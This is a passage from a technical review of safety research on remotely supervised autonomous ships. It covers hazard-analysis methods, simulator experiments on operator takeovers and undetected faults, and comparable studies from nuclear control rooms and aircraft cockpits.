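Øie and colleagues were mainly concerned that the system would raise no alarm when it failed to detect an object. The bridge operator would then have to be watching that ship at that moment to notice the object, and they did not think two people could watch three ships continuously. The same problem arises when the system misidentifies something. If it classifies a vessel that is fishing as an ordinary cargo ship, nothing prompts the system or the operator to check. They thought this could be worse than when the system detects that it can't identify the vessel.

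An alarm might not solve the problem either, because the operator relies largely on the same data as the ship's system. In one of their examples, the radar picks up a weak echo in high seas and then loses it, and the operator has to search a large area of rough water by camera. How much a person can add depends on why the system failed. An operator might recognise a raft in a grainy picture that the software couldn't interpret, but can't help if the camera didn't capture the raft. A procedure that told the operator to check the camera would have the same weakness as the hourly position checks on *Royal Majesty*.

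### Procedures, training, screens and automatic fallback

Øie and colleagues proposed several dozen safety measures and grouped them by purpose. The table groups the main ones by type instead, and adds an assessment of how much each type would help with an object that nobody has noticed.

| Type of measure | Main proposals | If no alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Keep someone at the desk; limit how many ships operators steer by hand at once; call nearby vessels by radio when detection is degraded | Useful if they schedule close watching for the difficult parts of a voyage |
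| Training | Teach the limits of the automation; practise manual control in simulators and on normal voyages | Useful for knowing when to look |
| Interface design | Rank alarms by importance; show how sure the system is about each object; mark the ship under manual control | Useful for doubtful objects, but not for undetected ones |
| Automatic fallback | Put the ships in a fallback state if the link is lost or the centre loses power; provide one emergency button for the whole fleet | Little use, because nothing triggers it |

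Most of the proposed procedures deal with staffing and workload. Øie and colleagues also wanted clear procedures for responding to system failures, but did not draft any. Several independent kinds of sensor that compare their results and test themselves would help the raft most. These measures are technical and fall outside all four types.

Some of the proposals are hard to reconcile with the study's assumptions about the ships. Øie and colleagues wanted proof that the navigation system fully complies with the collision regulations, including Rule 2, which refers to the ordinary practice of seamen. But they assumed that the system could follow only rules that don't depend on "good seamanship". The operator would have to supply the seamanship, possibly after spending minutes watching another ship. They also assumed that the ships sometimes need an operator's help to enter a fallback state,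 but the operator couldn't help if the link failed. They did recommend that last-resort fallback states not depend on the operator alone.

The fleet-wide measures carry their own risk. If one ship's emergency also made the other two stop, there could be three stationary ships in busy water instead of one.

### Counting ways to notice a problem

EMSA later commissioned DNV to develop a general method, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), because without specific rules each flag state might interpret safety differently. RBAT is meant to help judge whether a new use of automation or remote control is at least as safe as conventional shipping. A draft European Commission submission, *Union submission to the 107th session*, proposed the method to the IMO in 2023. *RBAT Method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) divides it into 19 steps, last revised in April 2025.

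In RBAT, analysts rate risk from how bad the worst outcome would be, how often the ship is in circumstances where it could happen, and how good the safeguards are. They don't normally have to estimate how likely a design or software fault is. If the only safeguard is fault detection built into the system that failed, they can rate protection no higher than "moderate". One effective independent safeguard raises the rating to "medium", two raise it to "high", and the scale continues up to four safeguards.

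Kvinnesland and colleagues think that, when dangers are rated separately, a kayak could be a greater remaining risk than another ship, even if the supervised ship meets kayaks less often. At five knots in a harbour, hitting another ship might only injure people, while hitting a kayak could kill someone. A kayak may also fail to show up on radar, which leaves fewer safeguards.

The method also deals with silent failures, which Kvinnesland and colleagues call "unannunciated". When the main difficulty is noticing a problem, analysts can't count more safeguards than there are independent ways to notice it. For example, an operator might be able to stop the ship, steer it by joystick or shut down its thrusters, but if the only way to notice the raft is a camera feed, these three actions count as one safeguard.

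Whether the operator contributes at all can depend on the type of monitoring. An active monitor might notice the raft without an alarm, which could raise the rating to "medium". A passive monitor would receive no alert, so the rating would stay at "moderate" at best. Kvinnesland and colleagues expect passive monitoring to lower the rating by one level in many scenarios, and suggest active monitoring where there is little time to detect a problem. The lower rating is a disadvantage of the passive monitoring that Rødseth and Wennersberg favour.

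RBAT may overrate active monitoring. Analysts use their own judgement to rate a safeguard as either adequate or inadequate, so an operator whose attention has drifted could still count as a full safeguard. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend a separate human reliability study when analysts are unsure, and simulator experiments can measure how operators perform. Kvinnesland and colleagues also list a procedure that doesn't match the situation as one reason to rule out a safeguard, and they warn against using procedures or training to excuse poor design.

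### Reusing what other centres have found

Each new pairing of a ship and a remote operations centre currently needs its own hazard analysis. Neurohr and colleagues proposed a shared database of hazards, causes and countermeasures to make certification more efficient. Analysts would start from the existing entries for a task such as entering port and add any new ones they found. The entries would cover four sources of hazard: the data link, the operator's screens and controls, the operator, and equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough for the task.

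Neurohr and colleagues also judged which of 15 methods could supply the entries. Only four covered every source of hazards, some with extensions: STPA, fault trees, Bayesian networks (which model how causes affect one another's probability) and a guideword method called HAZOP. They judged that RBAT does not cover hazards that originate with the operator, and suggested pairing it with a method that does. Their assessment was preliminary, and they did not examine how well each method works.

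The database is still a concept, but it could let every centre anticipate a fault that one centre had discovered unexpectedly. Its usefulness would depend greatly on how people worded the entries. "Bow thruster restarts position sensors" might seem irrelevant to a ship with different equipment, while "systems may share a power supply" is too general to remind anyone of the thruster.

Koo and Utne (2025), in *Adapting High Reliability Management Framework for Enhancing Resilience in Autonomous Ships*, drew on 15 journal articles to identify 16 characteristics that help a centre cope with any fault, including situation awareness, adaptive training and flexible automation. They matched these to four operating conditions, defined by how fast things change and how many options the operators have. They reserved predefined protocols for stable conditions with few options. For fast-changing conditions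 with few options, they emphasised adaptability and good emergency systems.

This is a reasonable case for operator judgement, but it doesn't fit the double steering failure very well. When a ship is drifting towards rocks, the situation changes fast and there are few options, so a scripted response such as dropping anchor may be the best one. Koo and Utne have not tested their framework in a working centre. They also noticed that learning from experience, usually central to resilience, did not emerge from the articles as a separate characteristic, and suggested that centres could analyse near misses.

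### What the lists leave out

Hazard analyses support procedures for foreseen faults well, but they cover only what the analysts imagined. One row in the SAFEMASS log is simply "hidden failure", with software updates and maintenance as possible causes. The suggested measures, analysing failures and verifying updates, are sensible for designers but give an operator nothing to do when a hidden failure appears.

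Combinations of faults are particularly easy to miss. In RBAT, analysts examine one function at a time and assume that related functions, including the power supply, are working. Someone analysing the position sensors could therefore overlook the thruster. Kvinnesland and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring a separate analysis of essential functions and checks for shared components, but analysts still have to know that the connection exists.

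A longer list of hazards isn't necessarily more complete. A company could estimate roughly how many hazards are missing by having two teams work separately, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one team finds 45 hazards and the other 40, with 30 on both lists. Together they have found 55, and the estimated total is 45 × 40 / 30 = 60, so about five are missing. But this assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams have the same training and use the same drawings, they will tend to miss the same obscure faults, and the number missing could be much higher than five.

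## Simulator experiments with remote ship operators

Hazard analysts have to judge whether an operator will notice a problem and respond in time, often based on little more than their own opinion. Researchers can test this by putting people at a simulated control desk, giving them a problem and recording what they do. So far, they have mostly varied conditions such as the number of ships and the time available, and have rarely varied the operator's instructions.

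### A ferry between two boats

The most informative experiment took place in Trondheim, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people, half of them licensed navigators and half people who regularly played computer games. Each person dealt first with a handover and then with a takeover. The researchers varied five conditions:

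- the operator's background (navigator or gamer)
- the time spent passively monitoring before the event (5 or 30 minutes)
- the number of vessels (one or three)
- the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds)
- decision support (on or off)

The experiment used a factorial design, which varies several conditions together instead of one at a time, so the same 32 people provided evidence on all five. Operators did worse with three vessels, with 20 seconds and without decision support. The longer wait bored them but had only a minor effect on their performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

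*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the same experiment to examine one collision scenario. The simulated vessel was a copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. In the test, stopping left the ferry in the path of a second boat. The automation could deal with one boat but not two, so the operator had to press a button to take control and then steer clear with a joystick. If the operator did nothing, the second boat hit the ferry 20 or 60 seconds after the danger arose.

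Cheng and colleagues describe the decision support as a pre-warning, an on-screen request to take over. The table gives the share of operators who took control before the collision.

| | 20 seconds, warning | 20 seconds, no warning | 60 seconds, with or without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries | 75% | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from only a few trials, so the exact values are imprecise, but the pattern is clear. The available time had a very strong effect on how quickly people took over (p < 0.0001, where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect). The warning (p = 0.007) and the number of ferries (p = 0.035) also had an effect. Some of the difference between operators with one ferry and those with three may be due to traffic, because those with three also had fifteen boats to watch, while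 those with one had fewer than ten.

Taking control in time did not guarantee a good result. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if the ferry was still at least the combined length of the two vessels away from both boats. By this standard, they estimate that 69% of takeovers were adequate with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. The boat hit the ferry before the operator had taken control in ten sessions, and afterwards in three more.

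Without the warning, the ferry's problem resembled a silent failure, since the automation carried on as designed and issued no request for help. It was a mild version, because the researchers had told participants to keep watching the screens, and the displays showed the other boats. An operator who relies on alerts, as Rødseth and Wennersberg recommend, could be looking at something else. That makes the zero in the table more worrying, even if it represents only a few people.

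### Navigators against gamers

Eleven of the 16 navigators held the highest class of Norwegian licence, which covers ships of any size. Yet the two groups took over at practically the same speed (p = 0.99). This seems to contradict the seafarers and trainers Emad and Ghosh interviewed, who wanted operators to have experience at sea.

The experiment is a weak test of that view because it required little of what seafarers know. Participants had to notice a boat, press a button and move a small, slow ferry with a joystick, which are things gamers practise. They did not have to work out why a machine had failed, judge how a loaded cargo ship would drift, or decide whether two alarms had one cause. In Rasmussen's terms, the work was mostly skill-based and rule-based. An engineer's or navigator's experience might make no difference to these tasks, yet make a big difference in handling the thruster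 fault.

The sample was also small. A simple comparison of two groups of 16 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation, which is large. The study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either group on some measures. An earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), reported that skill affected performance in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, and that the effect favoured the gamers. The published version describes both groups as having transferable skills, with neither ahead. Because the result changed between versions, companies shouldn't rely on it when choosing operators.

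Cheng and colleagues suggest splitting experience into parts, such as knowledge of navigational situations and skill with screens and controls. This would help because each group may have been better at one part and worse at another, leaving no difference overall.

### A compass that drifts without an alarm

The best experimental evidence on silent failures comes from a simulator of a conventional ship's bridge. For *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), researchers at Newcastle University tested 30 qualified officers and 30 cadets with at least 12 months at sea. Each kept a 30-minute watch with the ship on autopilot, while filling in a workbook and hearing routine alarms every five minutes.

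After twelve and a half minutes, the gyrocompass that guided the autopilot began to drift, and the ship turned to port by one degree a minute. The display connected to that compass still showed the planned heading of 270 degrees. A second, working gyrocompass would have shown about 253 degrees by the end. An alarm sounded only when the ship had strayed too far from its planned track, twelve and a half minutes after the fault began.

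Eighteen of the 60 people recognised the fault, only nine of them before the alarm. Most of those who noticed it did not fully diagnose it. Eight people switched the autopilot to the working compass, and three of those then asked the engine crew to test the steering gear, a step the researchers required for a correct diagnosis.

Just before the exercise, each participant had watched one of two five-minute videos. One covered situational awareness, complacency and the tendency to trust automation too much, and the other explained autopilots, electronic charts and radar. Of the 30 people who watched the first video, 15 recognised the fault, compared with three of the 30 who watched the second. Cadets who saw the first video did not differ significantly from qualified officers who saw the second, and the researchers concluded that the training mattered more than rank.

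A five-minute video is a quick way to raise detection from 10% to 50%, if the effect lasts. But participants went straight from the video to the simulator, and people who have just heard about the dangers of trusting automation will probably look for something wrong with it. The researchers recommend repeating the test an hour, a day or a week after the training. They also had no group without a video, so they can't tell how much the first video helped detection and how much the second one hurt it, perhaps by making the equipment seem more trustworthy.

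After the exercise, participants answered questions about their ship's speed and heading, the surrounding traffic and the alarms. Those who had missed the drifting compass scored slightly better than those who had found it, although the difference was not statistically significant. A centre using such a questionnaire to check its operators' awareness would therefore not have identified the people who missed the fault.

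A written routine would suit this fault. An officer who compared the two compasses every ten minutes would have found a gap of up to ten degrees at the first comparison after the drift began, even without suspecting a fault. The Newcastle experiment compared two kinds of training, so it can't show whether officers would have kept up such a routine while they had paperwork to do. The routine would also have to name both compasses, to avoid the mistake on *Royal Majesty*.

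### How long a takeover takes

Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate of less than a minute was much shorter than Porathe's, but the evidence so far supports it only for simple situations. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) cite the first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. In Trondheim, every operator who had 60 seconds took control in time, but in about three in ten takeovers at least one boat was already too close.

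The figures for merchant ships come from a survey, not an experiment. In 2025, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer (*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*). For a master resting in a cabin, the ship has in effect been running itself until that call. The table gives the average times the masters reported.

| Type of call | Time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Time available |
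|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 minutes | Not asked |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The masters had time to spare on average, but an average is a poor guide to T_MR, which is the longest time an operator needs. The longest time any master gave for an emergency was ten minutes. Nine of the 47 masters said they needed five minutes, in which a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. The masters' answers had almost no correlation with their experience (−0.007), so a centre can't assume that hiring more experienced masters will shorten the time.

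These times are recollections from a small group, and they include the walk to the bridge. A remote operator may already be at the desk, but won't have what the masters had, an officer who has been watching and can explain the problem. In the most stressful emergencies, masters rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37 cases. They rated the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment as effective in only 18, and as ineffective in 11. A centre that subtracts the walking time from the recalled times should also add time for the missing briefing.

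When Wróbel and colleagues asked in the survey for the most frequent reasons for a call, nobody mentioned fire. Some masters mentioned it only when asked about their most stressful experience. Procedure writers who hold a workshop and ask experienced people only what usually goes wrong may therefore miss dangers those people know well.

### Six ships at one desk

Rødseth and Wennersberg based their estimate partly on the control room proposed in the MUNIN project. Researchers had already tested a prototype of that room. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes how four master mariners and a ship's engineer prepared for about two hours, then worked through five scenarios over two days. The participants took turns as operator and captain, and the engineer handled the technical problems. The scenarios included a failed injection pump, heavy weather, and another ship that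 broke the collision regulations.

Each of the six ships had a dashboard with nine panels, covering subjects such as sailing. A green flag meant that everything was normal, a yellow flag that something needed the operator's attention, and a red flag that immediate action was needed. For a serious problem, the operator asked a supervisor to bring in the captain or engineer, then had to tell that person everything known about the situation.

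Operators had trouble handling alarms under this arrangement. One missed an alarm while busy with several tasks. Another participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it." Some alarms came late because the designers had set the thresholds badly, and the operators felt they had too little time to react. One person said things had happened quickly but without any sense of urgency. Participants wanted cameras and sound from the ship because they could not feel the waves or hear the engines and had trouble checking what the screens showed.

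Man and colleagues also traced some of the difficulties to the centre's hierarchy and rules, which could keep the team from sharing one understanding of the situation. A simple response time does not capture this drawback of the back-office arrangement. The specialist starts with no knowledge of the situation, and time passes while the operator explains it.

Trials with five people using an unfinished system can't provide an error rate, and faults in the screens caused some of the problems. The trials are more useful as a warning that operators may miss alarms. A failure that raises a flag on one of 54 panels counts as alarmed, but an operator looking at another ship may not notice it. Better equipment may not be enough to fix this. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* reports on another set of trials, with six people as shore-based operators, in which limits on what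 operators could perceive remained a problem even when the researchers assumed that every component was reliable.

### Showing operators what has changed

An operator who has spent ten minutes on one ship needs to know what happened to the others in the meantime. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested a simple aid for this at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They simulated dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses thrusters to keep a vessel in place.

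Twenty-two students who had never used such a system monitored nine readings, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. Some readings rose or fell abnormally, and others froze, as they might with a broken sensor. The researchers based these problems on records of real incidents and had two experienced operators check them. At the end of each monitoring period, a loud alarm signalled the student to respond as fast as possible. Every student worked with and without an interruption, and with and without an aid that pointed out significant changes.

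In an experiment by van der Kleij and colleagues, a support aid helped students recover their grasp of the situation after an interruption, but unexpectedly increased their mental workload when they had not been interrupted. The researchers therefore question whether such support should always be on. A control centre could show it only when an operator switches to a ship they haven't looked at for a while.

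This kind of aid is promising for unanticipated failures because it can show what changed even when the cause is unknown. In the thruster case, a list of recent changes might show the thruster starting, the voltage falling and the position sensors dropping out, in that order. The operator would still have to work out how these events were connected, and an experiment with students on a simplified display can't show how often professionals would do so.

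### A model that recognises unusual hazards

Decision support can also suggest what to do, or do it while the operator catches up. Conventional collision-avoidance software works with the positions and movements of objects. It can keep a ship away from a small boat, but does not know that the flag on the boat means there are divers in the water. Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret images and text, could fill this gap. Their system, called Semantic Lookout, works in four steps:

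1. A fast monitor checks the camera images and raises an alert when a scene looks unlike the vessel's previous experience.
2. Other software marks where the water is and draws several short, numbered routes on the image, all of which stay on it.
3. The vision-language model looks at the scene and picks one cautious route, or holds the vessel in position.
4. The operator can take over at any moment with a joystick. The system never changes the overall voyage plan.

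Christensen and colleagues tried several models on 40 harbour scenes. Models that responded in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower, more advanced ones. The researchers also asked people which manoeuvres were acceptable and which was best. The system's choices, each the majority of three answers, matched these judgements better than simple rules such as "hold position" or "keep going" did. In scenes with a fire, the system also kept the vessel further away. Finally, the researchers ran the whole sequence, from the alert to the operator taking control, on a real vessel in a harbour.

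The design combines script and judgement. People approve the types of manoeuvre in advance, as they would for any fallback state, but nobody has to list the hazards, because the model interprets the scene. It could therefore help with some situations that no procedure covers, and it gives the operator more time. In ten seconds, the Trondheim ferry would travel about 15 metres and a cargo ship at 15 knots about 77 metres, so the delay matters more at sea than in a canal, though a large ship should also detect hazards from further away.

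The simple rules are a weak baseline, and the researchers describe them as a stand-in for a proper collision-avoidance system. The system relies only on a camera, so it can't respond to a raft hidden by the dusk. It also depends on the first monitor raising an alert, and the researchers have only small-scale evidence that this will happen. It doesn't address faults inside the ship. The models date from 2025, however, and newer ones would probably interpret the scenes better or faster.

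Christensen and colleagues want systems like this to let one operator supervise many vessels, but they tested it with only one vessel. They know of no published demonstration in which a single operator reliably supervised several vessels in realistic conditions. The three-ship trial at Horten doesn't qualify, because it covered only machinery.

### The comparison nobody has made

No ship experiment appears to have directly compared operators who follow detailed procedures with operators who are free to use their judgement, although researchers have come closer in other industries. Veitch and colleagues varied the operators' background and working conditions, and the Newcastle researchers varied training.

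Lynch's doctoral thesis, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (2025), mostly uses methods other than simulator experiments. Lynch interviewed operators of uncrewed vessels, broke a remotely controlled survey into steps to predict the errors that the design could cause at each one, and developed a list of behaviours for rating teams of people and machines. The list includes communication, backing each other up and adapting to change. This work produces recommendations for designers, but can't show whether people handle faults better with a procedure or without one. The rating scheme could be useful for testing this.

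The simulation study *Eyes on the Bridge* (2025) tests a written routine more directly, examining how a systematic protocol for scanning camera feeds affects people who remotely operate bridges and locks. The protocol covers where to look but not what to do about a fault.

A proper comparison could use three groups of qualified operators with the same amount of training. The first would be told to follow detailed procedures. The second would be given goals and practice in diagnosis. The third would have the procedures plus explicit permission to depart from them when they don't fit the situation. Researchers would have to assign each operator to only one group, because operators who had learned the procedures would still know them when tested under another condition.

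Each operator would supervise three ships over several days, with long quiet periods and some false alarms. At unpredictable times, they would face the double steering failure, the worn engine part, the thruster that disables the position sensors, and the raft. These events should be spread out, because an operator who has just met one strange fault will expect another. One team should write the procedures from the ship's documents, and a second team that hasn't seen the procedures should choose the exact faults. Otherwise the researchers could decide the result in advance by picking faults that the procedures cover.

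The researchers should record when operators notice each fault, whether they find the cause and whether the ship stays safe. They should also count how often operators abandon a procedure that would have worked.

The smaller the difference between two groups, the more participants are needed to detect it. With the invented success rates used earlier for unforeseen faults (10% and 60%), researchers would need about a dozen people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the rates for foreseen faults (98% and 90%), they would need about 135 in each group. An experiment the size of the one in Trondheim might therefore be large enough to detect the difference for the thruster fault but not for the steering failure.

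The three groups might do equally badly on the worn engine part and the raft, so the researchers could also give half of each group a timetable of checks.

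## Experiments in nuclear control rooms and aircraft cockpits

Nuclear and aviation researchers have spent decades studying how trained crews respond to simulated faults. These crews work with very detailed emergency procedures, so the experiments are a good test of the limits of such procedures.

### Diagnose first, or act on the readings

To use an event-based procedure, a crew first has to diagnose what has happened, for example that a steam pipe has broken, and then open the procedure for that event. If the diagnosis is wrong, the crew follows the wrong procedure, as in the accident at Three Mile Island.

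After that accident the nuclear industry moved towards symptom-based procedures, which tell a crew how to respond to readings regardless of the cause. For instance, if the water level in a steam generator falls below a set value, the crew tries one way of restoring it and then another. This protects a few critical functions, such as cooling the reactor, while the crew looks for the cause.

A symptom-based page for a ship might begin "if the rudder does not follow commands" instead of "if a steering pump fails". The fallback states in the MASS Code work similarly. When the thruster disables the position sensors, a page headed "position lost" could have the operator stop manoeuvring and anchor. That might keep the ship safe before anyone connected the two faults, though the sensors would fail again the next time someone started the thruster. A symptom-based page would not help with the raft,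 because the raft changes no reading.

Nuclear plants combine the two approaches. At the American plants described below, a crew starts every emergency with the same procedure, which uses readings to direct them to a further procedure for the likely type of accident. Meanwhile a technical adviser watches the critical functions, and if one is seriously threatened, the crew moves to a procedure for restoring it. The crew has less to diagnose, but the people who designed the procedures had to foresee which readings would appear and in what order.

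### Emergencies that the procedures did not fit

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, examined whether crews with such procedures still needed to work out for themselves what was happening. They used the training simulators of two plants, with up to 11 crews at each, and analysed 38 runs. They used videotapes to identify everything the crews did that no procedure step called for.

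One emergency began with a leak from the reactor's high-pressure cooling system into a low-pressure system. A relief valve sent the escaping water to a tank inside the containment building around the reactor, and the tank burst. The resulting radiation made the fault look like an ordinary leak inside containment, so the procedures directed the crews to the page for that kind of leak.

At the first plant, crews eventually reached an instruction on the page to "try and identify and isolate the leakage", with no explanation of how to do it. Eight of the 11 crews reached an explanation that covered all the symptoms. Two thought there were two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea of the problem. An alarm from the low-pressure system had sounded early, but six crews missed it among the others. One of those six asked what could be feeding the burst tank, traced the pipes on a diagram and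 then found the alarm on a printout.

The second plant had a written route from that page to a procedure for this kind of leak, but eight of the nine crews in the analysis could not reach it by following the rules. Six of them came to the deciding step, which depended on whether there was radiation in a neighbouring building, before any had got there. When it did, nothing in the rules sent them back to that step. Even a rule written for the right fault can therefore fail if events happen in an unexpected order. Two crews got caught in a loop between two procedures and realised that they had to break out of it. All nine crews still suspected the right valves and asked for power to them, eight without waiting for a procedure step.

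The second plant's runs also provide evidence on silent failures. Roth and colleagues had suppressed the alarm from the low-pressure system, yet every crew eventually noticed its abnormal readings. Five crews had become suspicious because the reactor was losing water fast without the rise in containment humidity and radiation that an ordinary leak would cause. By contrast, most people in the Newcastle bridge experiment missed the drifting compass. The nuclear crews already knew they had an emergency and were looking for an explanation, whereas a remote operator whose screens showed no alarms would have no such reason to search.

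In another emergency, the crews lost the water supply that the steam generators needed to carry heat away from the reactor. At one plant, they restored the supply, then returned to a procedure with steps that would have cut it off again. Most crews noticed this and skipped those steps. At the other plant, the supply never came back and a leaking valve made conditions steadily worse. The procedure included a caution that crews might need to start an emergency injection of water "if conditions degrade". Most crews did not recognise that they had this discretion, and most waited for conditions to reach a definite threshold given elsewhere in the procedures.

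That result suggests that if a manual only gives remote operators general permission to leave a checklist, they could easily fail to use it. A company would probably do better to list signs that a checklist isn't working, such as a reading that moves the wrong way after two steps, and have operators practise leaving the checklist when they see those signs.

Roth and colleagues chose these emergencies to expose gaps in the procedures, so the study can't show how often such gaps occur. Every crew had procedures, so it also can't show how crews would have done without them. It is still good evidence that crews need judgement even when their procedures are very detailed. But the crews' judgement was fallible too, since in each scenario at least one crew had difficulty finding the source of the problem.

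### Practising for surprise

If procedures will always have gaps, a company can try to train people to cope with them, but the usual emergency training may not do this. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams reported on 18 airline pilots who faced three emergencies that they regularly rehearsed, including an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when an emergency came as it did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when it came unexpectedly. In training they usually knew what was coming, so they had practised the response but had rarely needed to recognise the problem.

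A simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology tested a remedy on 20 airline pilots, using a light twin-engined aircraft largely unfamiliar to them. All practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten knew which failure to expect and repeated it several times before moving on to the next. The other ten practised the failures in a mixed order, with changes in the timing, the wind and the engine affected, and were told what had gone wrong only after their first attempt at each.

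In the main test, one engine dropped to 40% of its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each type of failure but not both at once, and they had to work out for themselves how to land.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Ease of understanding the events (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |
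| Surprise (1 to 5) | 2.50 | 3.10 |

This is a large difference for half an hour of practice, although the groups were small and the test came soon afterwards. The pilots with varied practice did not name the failures any faster, but they managed power and speed better, probably because they had learned how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust instead of memorising one fixed response.

The experiment also included a surprise unrelated to the practice, in which the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, and here the two groups did not differ significantly. So varied practice seems to help people with new combinations of problems they have already met, but there is no sign here that it helps them handle surprises in general. A remote centre could vary its steering drills by changing the weather, the traffic and the pump that fails, and by mixing in other faults. This might prepare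 operators for a steering failure on a ship that is also short of power. For the thruster fault, they would probably need practice with electrical problems that affect several systems at once.

Pilots may also lose different skills at different rates. Casner and colleagues (2014) found in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that pilots who used automation kept their ability to scan instruments and control an aircraft reasonably well. How well they kept the thinking skills needed for manual flying seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. Remote operators may therefore be more at risk of losing the ability to keep track of what a ship is doing than the ability to steer by hand, which was Porathe's worry. This is another argument against the purely passive monitoring that Rødseth and Wennersberg favour, at least for operators who might have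 to take over.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation can carry out part of a procedure, and researchers disagree about how this affects the people who supervise the automation. They say automation has a higher degree if it does more of one function, such as analysing information, or if it also performs a later function, such as choosing an action.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, people did better in routine work but worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall", and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

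The table gives the average rank correlations from the meta-analysis. A value of +1 would mean that the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 that it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

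The trade-off was much steeper when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. The correlation with performance after a failure was then −0.90, but this figure appears to come from only two experiments. If more experiments confirmed it, it would be a good reason to let software show a remote operator what has changed but leave the choice of action to the operator. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, most of which used fairly simple tasks.

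Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system, by hand or with a computer that did varying amounts of the work. Greater automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with a failure or change their workload. It improved their awareness of the situation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

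Wickens and colleagues made several objections to this study:

- **What failed.** A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer that helped with the procedures went on working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- **Awareness.** The crews rated how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
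- **Missing comparison.** The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- **Sample size.** With eight crews in each condition, the researchers might have missed a real effect.
- **The crews' own ratings.** When asked about feeling out of touch with the process, the crews gave answers that did fit the lumberjack effect.

The most important objection is about what failed, and it helps reconcile the two sets of results. A crew with a reliable assistant may handle a broken valve as well as before, or better, because the assistant leaves them more time to think. The same crew might still do badly if the assistant skipped a step or gave wrong advice. On a ship, Jamieson and Skraaning's result is more relevant when a steering pump fails and the software correctly guides the operator through the checklist, while the lumberjack effect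 is more relevant when the navigation software misses the raft or starts the wrong fallback sequence.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) gives Jamieson and Skraaning's position some further support by reanalysing earlier simulator studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on failures, awareness or workload, but most participants were engineers working alone, not licensed operators working in crews. In another, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers judged that operators had probably lost track of the process in 17 of 144 cases, but concluded after closer analysis that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. They also defended their measure of awareness, which had responded to differences between scenarios in another experiment.

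Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that any such model can forecast performance in complex work. In a reply to another critic, they argued that complex technical systems are essentially unpredictable, and that researchers should build up principles from realistic cases instead. This is a good reason not to choose a degree of automation from a correlation table. But a company still has to decide how much to automate, and it would be unwise to treat a few null results as proof that more automation carries no risk.

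Since 2024 the debate has shifted to what counts as an automation failure. Fifteen commentaries in one journal discussed a classification that separates simple breakdowns from cases in which automation works as intended but outside the conditions it was designed for. Many contributors thought experiments should include more realistic kinds of failure. One commentary reviewed experiments on automated driving and found only two that included failures of the wider, systemic kind. The raft at dusk is an example of that neglected kind. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied how automating nuclear procedures affects workload and trust.

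### What carries over to ships

The time available to respond to a fault varies more at sea than in nuclear plants or aircraft. In the nuclear experiment, one crew first mentioned the burst tank 40 minutes after the reactor had shut down. A ship adrift on the open sea may allow that much time for diagnosis, so the nuclear evidence on reasoning through a fault should apply fairly well there. The crew of the *Dali* had about four minutes, which is closer to an emergency on take-off. In harbours and narrow channels, operators will therefore depend more on practised responses and on fallback states that need no diagnosis.

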